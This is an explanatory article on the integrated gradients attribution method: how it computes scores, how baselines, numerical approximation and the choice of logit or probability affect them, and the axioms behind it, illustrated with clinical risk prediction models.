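# Integrated gradients: how the method explains neural network predictions, where it misleads, and its use in auditing clinical risk models

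## What does it mean to explain one prediction?

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining the output of a neural network. It takes a single prediction, such as a 60 percent chance that a patient will lose control of her asthma, and divides it among the network's inputs, giving each a positive or negative score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tried it on networks that label photographs, grade eye disease, translate sentences and screen molecules. Researchers have since applied it to models that predict patients' outcomes from their health records. A wrong prediction from these models can harm a patient, and the people acting on it usually cannot tell what it was based on.

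### From a health record to one number

A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, the features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and returns an output, which here is a single number $F(x)$. A feature might be the brightness of a pixel or the level of potassium in a blood sample. The network computes its output through layers of simple units. A common kind of unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the known outcomes of past cases. After that the weights stay fixed, and anyone who has the network can compute $F$ for any input. They can also inspect every step of the calculation, but there are far too many steps for anyone to follow.

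A clinical risk model is a function of this kind whose output estimates a patient's chance of some outcome, such as death, deterioration or cancer. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) distinguishes this from diagnosis, where the model helps to detect a disease that is usually already present, while a risk model concerns what may happen in the near or distant future.

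The input typically comes from an electronic health record, the file that a hospital or clinic keeps on each patient. The record holds laboratory values, free-text notes, and standard codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, nearly all with a time stamp. For example, BERT-LER, the model in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026), draws on records of 75 million patients. Its vocabulary includes about 65,000 diagnosis codes from one coding system and 4,680 codes for laboratory tests. For each patient, the model takes in a sequence of up to 512 entries covering at most five years, and each entry includes the number of days since the first event.

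A network can't do arithmetic on a diagnosis code, which is only a label, so it replaces each code with an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training to capture whatever about the code helps prediction. For laboratory results, Du and colleagues also sort each result into one of ten bands, from the lowest tenth of values to the highest, and add an embedding for the band to the embedding for the test. Strictly speaking, the features are now the coordinates of these embeddings, which mean nothing to a doctor, so Du and colleagues add up the scores of all the coordinates belonging to one event. The score for a potassium test therefore reflects both that somebody ordered the test and whether the result was high or low.

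The same method can be applied to clinical notes, word by word. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025), a study of deaths in intensive care, combines a model of vital signs with a model of clinical notes and uses integrated gradients on both. For each patient, the clinician gets a short list of things that raise the predicted risk, such as the phrase "poor prognosis", and another of things that lower it, such as "transfer to step-down", a move to a less intensive ward.

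The last layer of a risk model usually produces a raw score, the logit, which can be any number. The sigmoid function $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ then converts the logit $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 corresponds to 50 percent, 2 to about 88 percent, 4 to about 98 percent and 6 to about 99.8 percent. Raising the logit from 0 to 2 adds about 38 percentage points, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than two. An explanation of the logit can therefore look quite different from an explanation of the probability for the same patient. The intensive-care study explains the probability.

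### Why hospitals ask what a prediction rests on

A model's accuracy does not show which information its predictions depend on, and health records reflect more than the patient's health. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 kinds of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, whether the test was ordered was associated with the odds of surviving three years, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order (hour, weekday, frequency) predicted survival more accurately than the result did. Presumably, a doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is already worried about the patient. A model that relies on such signals can be accurate and still add little, because its predictions reflect concerns the doctors already had, and it may fail in a hospital with different ordering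 habits.

More recently, Du and colleagues hid all the laboratory values from a version of the BERT-LER model but left in the fact that each test took place. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. For loss of asthma control, it fell only from 0.682 to 0.676. For predicting abnormally low sodium, where the value obviously matters, it fell from 0.867 to 0.698. The asthma model therefore probably relies little on how high or low the results were, which the headline accuracy alone would not reveal. Du and colleagues warn that the scores of laboratory tests may partly reflect where and why somebody ordered them.

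Clinicians also have to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients, even where no law requires an explanation, as Mesinovic et al. point out. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software for clinicians as a medical device unless it meets four criteria. One is that the clinician can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers describe the method, the data and the validation results in plain language, and that the software flag missing or unexpected values for the patient at hand. An attribution might supply part of this information, but it can't replace knowing which patients the training data came from.

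The FDA does not accept that anyone can do such a review under time pressure. It does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from a few familiar measurements, but it still treats the same software as a device if the software predicts an event within 24 hours. The FDA would probably still regulate a model that warns of sudden deterioration on a ward, however good its explanations are.

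### Credit needs a comparison

An attribution is a list of scores, one for each feature, measuring how much each contributed to one prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues define the scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$ as contributions to the prediction $F(x)$ relative to a second input, the baseline $x'$. They reason that when people blame a cause, they at least implicitly consider what would have happened without it. The baseline represents the absence of the cause, such as a black image for a photograph or an embedding of all zeros for a word.

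The explanation of a prediction depends on what the patient is compared with, as a made-up model shows. Suppose a risk score equals 0.04 times the patient's age plus 0.5 times the blood lactate, a substance that rises when tissues lack oxygen. A patient of 80 with a lactate of 4 scores 5.2. Multiplying each weight by its value gives 3.2 for age and 2.0 for lactate, which makes age the main reason for her score when she is compared with a newborn who has no lactate. A 70-year-old with a lactate of 1 scores 3.3. If she is compared with that patient instead, age accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 difference and lactate for 1.5. The main reason changes from age to lactate, even though the model is very simple and nobody disputes how it works.

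Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found a milder version of this in a real dataset of loans. Their model gave one high-income applicant a default risk of 0.28, enough for rejection. They split the prediction among the features using Shapley values, a method from game theory that switches features from the comparison case's values to the applicant's in every possible order and averages each feature's effect. When the comparison was with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each got an attribution of 0.00. When it was with accepted applicants only, whose average was 0.05, they got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times. The shifts are small, but an applicant who saw only the first set of numbers would conclude that income had nothing to do with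 the rejection.

Merrick and Taly tie this to research in psychology, which holds that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. A student who got a B+ wants to know what separated her essay from those that got an A-, and a comparison with the class average is of little use to her. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest choosing the comparison by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The average prediction is a popular choice, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no case in the data with that prediction. If a model predicts a risk near 5 percent for most patients and near 90 percent for the rest, an explanation against an average of 20 percent compares each patient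 with a prediction that no patient received.

An explanation of one prediction is called a local explanation. A global explanation summarizes what a model relies on across many cases. Du and colleagues provide both. For a hypothetical 40-year-old woman with a predicted 60 percent chance of losing control of her asthma, they shade every entry in her record by its score. For the whole test set, they rank the codes with the strongest scores, and asthma severity codes and inhalers such as albuterol come near the top.

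A ranking like that helps a hospital decide whether the model as a whole makes sense. It explains little about the woman's prediction, which may depend on something rare. Averaging over patients can also hide a feature completely, because positive and negative scores cancel. Merrick and Taly found the same problem when they explained a single prediction of hourly bicycle rentals by comparing it with many different reference hours. The time of day had an average attribution close to zero, although it was the largest factor in over 60 percent of the individual comparisons.

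### Why the slope at the input is not enough

In the lactate example, the explanation relied mostly on the weights. A deep network has no single weight per feature, but it does have a gradient, the list of slopes that measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value is therefore a natural first attempt at an attribution, and Sundararajan and colleagues also start from it.

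The trouble is that a slope describes only the immediate neighborhood of one point. They show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

| $x$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | $f(x)$ | slope of $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Since there is only one feature, it should get all the credit for that change. But the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, which is called saturation, so the slope at 2 is zero, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 from the baseline gives zero credit. The slope at the baseline is 1, so using that instead gives a credit of 2 for a change of only 1.

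With two inputs, deleting features one at a time can also fail. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network equivalent to $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so each looks irrelevant on its own, but setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. The same problem arises when a patient has two alarming findings, either of which would have been enough for a high risk score.

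The sigmoid at the end of a risk model also flattens. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted risk. The slope is 0.25 at a risk of 50 percent and about 0.01 at 99 percent, so the gradient of the probability is smallest for patients whose predicted risk is near 0 or 100 percent. This does less harm than saturation in a ReLU, because the sigmoid shrinks the slopes of all features by the same factor and keeps their ranking, while a flat ReLU can remove one feature's gradient and leave another's unchanged.

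Several methods compete to do the job of attribution, and most of them will come up again:

- Gradient times input multiplies each feature by the slope at the input, which amounts to a comparison with zero.
- DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the activity of every unit in the network with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the features.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, hands the output score back through the network layer by layer while keeping its total constant.
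- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses Shapley values to explain how a prediction departs from the model's average output.

Integrated gradients adds up the ordinary gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In the one-variable network, it therefore includes the rise in output between 0 and 1 as well as the flat stretch after it.

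## How does integrated gradients compute an attribution?

Integrated gradients gives feature $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network's output, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. The number $\alpha$ marks a position on the straight line between them. At $\alpha = 0$ we are at the baseline, at $\alpha = 1$ we are at the input, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ every feature has the average of its two values. The fraction $\partial F / \partial x_i$ is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at that position, and the integral is the average of this slope over the whole line.

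The method then multiplies the average slope by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the feature's values in the input and the baseline. A slope is a change in output per unit of the feature, so the product is in the units of the output, such as percentage points of risk. If the two values are the same, the feature's score is zero, however much the model depends on it.

Integrated gradients handles the saturated network from the previous section, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line from baseline to input and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in output. In the two-input network where deleting either input changed nothing, each input gets a score of 0.5.

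### A patient with raised creatinine and lactate

Suppose a made-up model computes a patient's risk of death as

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(-3 + c + 2l)$$

where $c$ is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and $l$ is lactate. Both are standardised, which means that 0 is the average patient's value and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Our patient has $c = 1$ and $l = 1$, and the baseline is the average patient, with $c = 0$ and $l = 0$. The risk is 0.047 at the baseline and 0.500 for the patient. How much of the difference comes from each test?

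Both features equal $\alpha$ along the line, so the logit is $-3 + 3\alpha$. The sigmoid has slope $p(1-p)$, so the slope of the risk is $p(1-p)$ with respect to creatinine and $2p(1-p)$ with respect to lactate.

| $\alpha$ | logit | risk $p$ | slope for creatinine | slope for lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -3 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| 1/3 | -2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.210 |
| 2/3 | -1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 0.393 |
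| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

This model is simple enough to integrate by hand. As $\alpha$ grows, the risk rises at the rate $3p(1-p)$, so creatinine's attribution, the integral of $p(1-p)$, is a third of the total rise, or about 0.151. Lactate's is twice as large, about 0.302. The two attributions sum to 0.453, the difference between the two risks.

Attributions can also be negative. For another patient with $c = 1$ and $l = -0.5$, the two terms cancel, so the logit stays at -3 and the risk at 0.047 along the whole line. Creatinine still gets about +0.045 and lactate about -0.045. The average patient has the same risk, but both of their scores would be zero.

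### Why the scores add up to the change in risk

The formula comes from asking how fast the output changes as we move along the line. Write the position on the line as $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Each feature moves at the constant speed $x_i - x'_i$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

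At every point along the path, the change in output is a sum with one term per feature. Integrated gradients adds up each feature's term from the baseline to the input. Each term includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) derives as the speed at which the feature moves along the path.

Completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the difference in outputs, needs one more line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating a function's rate of change gives its total change, so

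$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\gamma(\alpha))\,d\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x).$$

The second equality comes from replacing the rate of change with the sum above and integrating each feature's term separately. The proof needs the slopes to exist along the line. A ReLU has no slope at its kink at zero, but a few isolated kinks don't affect an integral. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore ask only that $F$ be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which covers networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling. Strictly, this condition isn't sufficient, because a line could run exactly along a kink. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the line from (0,0) to (1,1) lies on the kink for its entire length. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies the method to financial forecasts, states the safer condition that $F$ is differentiable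 along the path.

*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that scores defined by a path satisfy completeness whichever path is used. Choosing a straight line over a curved one therefore needs a justification other than completeness.

### From an integral to a loop

For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so software approximates it with a finite number of points. The procedure is:

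1. Choose the output to explain, such as the probability of death, and a baseline.
2. Compute $m$ intermediate inputs spaced along the line from the baseline to the input.
3. Run the network on each of them and compute the gradient of the chosen output.
4. Average the gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by $x_i - x'_i$.
6. Add up the scores and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$. If they disagree, increase $m$ and repeat.

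One gradient computation gives the slopes for all features at once, so the number of computations depends on $m$, not on the number of features. For the same $m$, a patient record with 500 entries requires the same number of computations as a record with two.

Sundararajan and colleagues place the points at $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$, which makes the average a right-hand Riemann sum:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

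With $m = 1$, the only point is the input itself. For the patient with creatinine and lactate both at 1, this gives attributions of 0.250 and 0.500, the same as gradient times input. They total 0.750, but the true change is 0.453. With three steps, we average the last three rows of the table and get 0.184 and 0.368, which total 0.552. It takes 14 steps to bring the total within 5 percent of the true change.

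The sum is too high because the slope rises along the whole line and each step uses the slope at its far end. A left-hand sum, which uses the near end, is too low, at 0.347 with three steps. A proof in *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses the fact that the left and right sums bracket the true value when the slope only rises along the path. In general, the error depends on how fast the slope changes. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound in which each step contributes half the rate of change of the slope times the square of the step's length. Doubling the number of equal steps therefore roughly halves the error, and placing more points where the slope changes quickly also helps reduce it.

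In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the approximation within 5 percent, and they advised developers to check the sum. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for their translation model, which they said was because the model was highly nonlinear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) also used more steps for language models. It tested nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on four models, then settled on 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly.

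Standard software uses far fewer steps by default. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the documentation for a PyTorch library, lists a default of 50 steps. Seldon's *integrated gradients* lists the same default for a library that works with Keras models. A TensorFlow tutorial also defaults to 50, but it uses 240 to explain a model's prediction for a photograph of a fireboat and warns that an accurate answer can take thousands.

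Fifty steps give a more accurate result in these libraries than in the 2017 formula, because both libraries use Gauss-Legendre quadrature by default. This rule chooses the spacing and weights of the points so that $m$ points integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly. In our example, three points give a total of 0.452 with this rule and 0.552 with the right-hand sum. The advantage is largest when the slope changes smoothly, as it does here. It is smaller in a ReLU network, where the slope jumps from one value to another, because polynomials fit jumps poorly.

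In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the network to suit the integration rule. They built a network for graphs, such as molecules, that uses only linear operations and squares, so its logit is a polynomial in the features. With four blocks of these operations, the slope along the line has degree at most 15, and eight points give the exact integral up to rounding. The network's accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary network's on all five benchmarks. This doesn't help a hospital that already has a model with ReLUs, but it shows that the approximation error isn't inherent in integrated gradients.

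### When the sum check passes and the scores are wrong

The check in step 6 compares two totals, so it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel out. For the earlier patient, whose raised creatinine and low lactate left the risk unchanged, the true scores are +0.045 and -0.045, but any pair of opposite numbers, or two zeros, would also pass the check.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured the approximation error by computing the exact scores. A ReLU network is linear between kinks, so its gradient is constant on each piece of the line from the baseline to the input. An algorithm can find every kink on the line, take one gradient per piece and add up the results to get exact scores. For three networks that classify small photographs, the study increased the number of steps until the approximate scores passed the sum check, then compared them with the exact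 ones. The average errors were 24, 25 and 45 percent.

Reaching 5 percent reliably took an average of about 137, 150 and 269 steps with the left-hand sum, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at both ends of each step, needed about 92, 92 and 223. The exact method needed far more gradients, between about 2,600 and 14,000 per image, so it makes more sense to run it on a sample of cases, see how many steps the approximation needs, and use that number from then on. These models classified images with thousands of pixels. The errors could be smaller for a model with a few dozen laboratory values, but I know of no reason to assume so without checking.

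Another check is to double the number of steps and see whether the scores change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting models of the Earth system, does this by correlating the scores from $m$ steps with those from $2m$. Correlation is a weak test, though. In the creatinine and lactate model, lactate's score is exactly twice creatinine's at any number of steps, so the correlation is perfect even when the total is 0.750. Comparing the values themselves is more informative. Going from three right-hand steps to six lowers creatinine's score from 0.184 to 0.168, a sign that it hasn't settled.

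Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, found the same problem with a language model that answers medical questions. They explained the model's uncertainty about an answer, measured from 0 to 1, using expected gradients, a variant that averages over many baselines drawn from data. On four made-up cases, taking more samples hardly changed the ranking of the words, with a median correlation of 0.995, but the median gap between the sum of the scores and the total they should have reached was 0.065. With an all-zero baseline, the rankings still correlated at 0.984, but the median gap was 0.643, which is large on that scale. Integrated gradients with more points and higher numerical precision brought the gap below 0.00002 for one type of baseline. Four cases can't establish how common this problem is, but they do show that a stable ranking doesn't guarantee accurate values.

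Captum reports the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the model's output from baseline to input only if the user requests it. If the user supplies no baseline, Captum uses zeros. A baseline of zeros represents a patient with average values if the inputs are standardised, but a patient with a blood pressure of zero if they are raw.

### Probability or logit

The example so far has explained the probability. The same patient's logit rises from -3 to 0, and because the logit is a weighted sum, its slopes are 1 and 2 everywhere. Creatinine gets an attribution of 1 and lactate gets 2, with no approximation error even at one step. These attributions are in log-odds, not percentage points.

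In this model the choice changes the size of the scores but not their ratio. That is a coincidence of its simplicity. Suppose lactate matters only above half a standard deviation, and twice as much from there on:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-3 + c + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(l - 0.5)\big)$$

The patient's risk is still 0.500 and the baseline's is still 0.047. For the logit, creatinine again gets an attribution of 1 and lactate gets 2. For the probability, creatinine gets 0.113 and lactate gets 0.339, which is three times as much instead of twice. The ratio changes because the sigmoid is steeper near a risk of 0.5 than near 0.05. Lactate raises the logit only on the second half of the line, where each unit of logit adds more to the risk, while half of creatinine's effect on the logit comes on the first half, where the sigmoid is flatter.

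Some models have one logit per class and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) note that adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the creatinine and lactate model has a logit of $-3 + c + 2l$ for death and 0 for survival. Adding $5c$ to both gives the same predictions, but raises creatinine's attribution for the death logit from 1 to 6, above lactate's. Lerma and Lucas conclude that integrated gradients should explain the probabilities rather than the logits. The usual reason for preferring logits is that the gradient of a probability vanishes when the model is confident, but this matters less for integrated gradients because it collects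 gradients along the whole line.

Not all experiments support their view. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that integration-based methods did better when they explained logits. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) calls the question debated and notes that most class activation mapping (CAM) methods use logits, although explaining logits can also highlight regions that belong to other classes.

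Many clinical models can avoid this problem. If a model has a single sigmoid output, the probability determines the logit, so there is no hidden quantity to add. If it has a logit for each of two classes, one can explain the difference between them, because anything added to both cancels. *Beyond Attention* (2026) does this for a model that uses the microbes in people's samples to separate patients with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people. A positive score is evidence for disease, and a negative score is evidence for health. One must still choose between explaining probabilities, which suit a doctor who thinks in percentages, and logits, which suit a developer who wants to see how the model combines evidence before the sigmoid compresses it.

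### Words and diagnosis codes

There is no point halfway between "asthma" and "no asthma" in a list of codes, but there is one between two embeddings, so the method runs on the embeddings and gives a score to every coordinate. If code $i$ has the embedding $e_i$ with $d$ coordinates, and the baseline has $e'_i$ in its place, the code's score is the sum

$$A_i = \sum_{j=1}^d (e_{ij} - e'_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

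with the slopes taken along the line as before. Summing only regroups the terms, so the scores of all the codes still add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Du and colleagues, who add up their scores this way, use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. For their translation model, Sundararajan and colleagues set every word's embedding to zero but kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence. The markers are then the same in the baseline and the input, and their scores are zero.

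Some studies drop the signs of the coordinate scores before combining them. Suppose a code has two coordinates that score +0.20 and -0.06. The signed sum is 0.14, which is what the code contributed. The sum of absolute values is 0.26, and the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, is about 0.21. *ExBEHRT* (2023), a model of health records that gives each code 288 coordinates, adds absolute values. Its scores can rank the codes by influence, but a doctor can't tell from them whether a code raised or lowered the risk, and they no longer sum to the change in the prediction. Achara and colleagues rank words by the Euclidean length and use the signed sum to check the total.

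Du and colleagues' model adds an embedding for each laboratory test to one for its result band, and they give the two a single joint score. The network in *Beyond Attention* similarly adds an embedding for each microbe's species to one for its abundance, but the study scores the two parts separately. Doing the same with a health record would seem to separate the credit for ordering a potassium test from the credit for its result. However, the model's behavior doesn't fully determine this split. If we subtract a fixed vector from every band embedding and add it to every test embedding, the sums and predictions stay the same, but with a baseline of zeros, credit moves from the result to the order. The combined score doesn't change.

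With text, it is also easy to explain the wrong comparison. Integrated gradients subtracts the baseline from the input position by position, so both must be the same length. Achara and colleagues compared questions that included a test result with versions that left it out, so they had to pad and realign the shorter text. In one case, adding the result lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479 when the model processed both texts normally, but raised it by 0.003 when the shorter text was realigned. The attributions also added up to 0.003, so they passed the sum check while explaining a difference almost unrelated to the original one. Running the model on the baseline before and after padding and realignment would catch the error and takes two predictions.

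## What do the two axioms demand, and which methods break them?

Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Experiments can't easily settle which method is right, because nobody has the true scores to compare with, and an odd explanation may come from a fault in the method or in the model. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that could tell these faults apart, so they proposed two axioms, sensitivity and implementation invariance, which are properties a method should have whatever model it explains.

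### Sensitivity and the dummy axiom

Let $A_i(x, x', F)$ be the score that a method gives feature $i$ when it explains the output of $F$ at input $x$ against baseline $x'$. Sensitivity requires that

$$\text{if } x \text{ and } x' \text{ differ only in feature } i \text{ and } F(x) \neq F(x'), \text{ then } A_i(x, x', F) \neq 0.$$

Suppose two patients have identical records except for their lactate, and the model gives one a risk of 5 percent and the other 50 percent. Only lactate can account for the difference, so a method that gives it a score of zero is wrong about the model. The axiom is hard to dispute, partly because it requires only a nonzero score. A lactate score of 0.001 or even a negative score would satisfy it.

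Sundararajan and colleagues add a companion axiom, which they call Sensitivity(b) and other papers call the dummy axiom. If the function does not depend on a feature, that feature's score must be zero for every input and baseline. For example, a network may take the patient's bed number as an input but multiply it by zero. An auditor who saw a non-zero score for the bed number would look for a fault that isn't there.

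"Does not depend" has to refer to the whole function, not just to inputs close to one patient's. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that a local version of the dummy axiom contradicts completeness. Their proof uses a step function, such as an alarm that outputs 1 when lactate is above 2 and 0 otherwise. For a patient with a lactate of 6, small changes to any feature leave the output the same, so a local axiom would set every score to zero. But if the baseline has a lactate of 1, completeness requires the scores to add up to 1. They also show that completeness needs a baseline. Without one, the scores would have to add up to the model's output. This is impossible for a model that gives every patient a risk of 5 percent, because it depends on no feature and the dummy axiom therefore sets every score to zero.

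Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and the dummy axiom are too restrictive. Their main argument is a theorem about methods that satisfy both axioms, linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the models' scores) and a stability condition. Any such method gives the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder, so it might share the known problems of gradient times input. But their bound on the remainder grows with the curvature of the function. The more closely a smooth function approximates a ReLU, the more sharply it must bend near the kink, so the bound is of little use for networks where saturation makes integrated gradients and gradient times input differ.

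### Methods that give zero to a feature that matters

Gradients break Sensitivity in the saturated one-variable network, where the slope at the input is zero although the output has changed. Methods that fit a simple model to the network's outputs near the input, such as LIME, can fail the same way if they sample only from the flat region.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation fail for a different reason. Both send a signal backwards from the output to the features, as an ordinary gradient computation does, but they discard the signal at any ReLU where it arrives with a negative sign. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the network

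$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At (3, 0) the output is 2, and at (3, 1) it is 1. Only $x_2$ differs, so Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for $x_2$. But the network subtracts $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, so the signal that reaches this unit is negative, and both methods discard it and give $x_2$ a score of zero for every input. In a clinical risk model, this could hide a finding that lowers the risk, so the doctor would see only the findings that raise it.

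### Completeness does not guarantee Sensitivity

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients satisfies Sensitivity because completeness implies it. They reasoned that if only one feature differs from the baseline, its score must equal the whole change in output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that this also requires the unchanged features to get zero. A rule that always assigns the entire change in risk to the patient's age produces scores that add up correctly, but it gives lactate zero even when two patients differ only in lactate.

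Integrated gradients meets the extra condition because it multiplies each average slope by $x_i - x'_i$. Every path method with a monotone path, along which each feature moves in only one direction, also meets it. A feature that starts and ends at the same value can't move along such a path, so it gets no credit.

A path that doubles back can break Sensitivity. Lundstrom and colleagues use a detour from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and finally to (1, 0). Apply it to the function $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$, which is 0 at the start and 1 at the end:

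| Leg of the path | Feature that moves | Change in $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 1) | $x_2$ | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (1, 1) | $x_1$ | 0 |
| (1, 1) to (1, 0) | $x_2$ | 1 |

The baseline and the input differ only in $x_1$, yet $x_1$ gets a score of 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. The scores still add up to the change in output. The straight-line path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) would give $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

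### Real patients differ in more than one value

A real patient differs from the average patient in nearly every laboratory value, so Sensitivity does not directly constrain her scores. The same limitation applies to the method in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), which follows a path from the input to an endpoint that it finds by exploring. The method's scores approximately add up to the change in the model's loss along the path. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that this doesn't establish Sensitivity, because the endpoint generally differs from the input in many features.

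In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) extend the axiom to several features at once. Their property, Sensitivity-$n$, requires the scores of any $n$ features to add up to the change in output when those features are set to zero. They prove that none of the methods they compare, including integrated gradients, satisfies this for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly.

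In the earlier case of two alarming findings, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1. Scores that measured the effect of removing each finding would therefore both have to be 0, yet also add up to 1. Integrated gradients gives each finding 0.5, which is a reasonable way to share the credit but a wrong estimate of the effect of removing one finding.

Some very bad methods also satisfy the axioms. One example is to divide the change in output equally among all the features the model depends on. This rule satisfies Sensitivity, the dummy axiom and completeness, although Linearity would rule it out. For the earlier patient with raised creatinine and lactate, it gives each test 0.226, even though lactate has twice the weight in the model. So although we have good reason to distrust a method that breaks Sensitivity, satisfying it is only weak evidence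 in a method's favor.

### Implementation invariance

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. Implementation invariance requires that they also get the same attributions:

$$\text{if } F(z) = G(z) \text{ for all } z, \text{ then } A_i(x, x', F) = A_i(x, x', G) \text{ for all } i, x \text{ and } x'.$$

We can change a network without changing its function, for example by reordering the units in a layer, or by doubling all the weights going into a ReLU and halving the weights coming out. Training can end at either version depending on the random numbers it started from. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, a definition that does not involve how the network is built. *Explaining Explanations* adds that without the axiom, scores may reflect unimportant details of the network's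 structure rather than how its output varies with its input.

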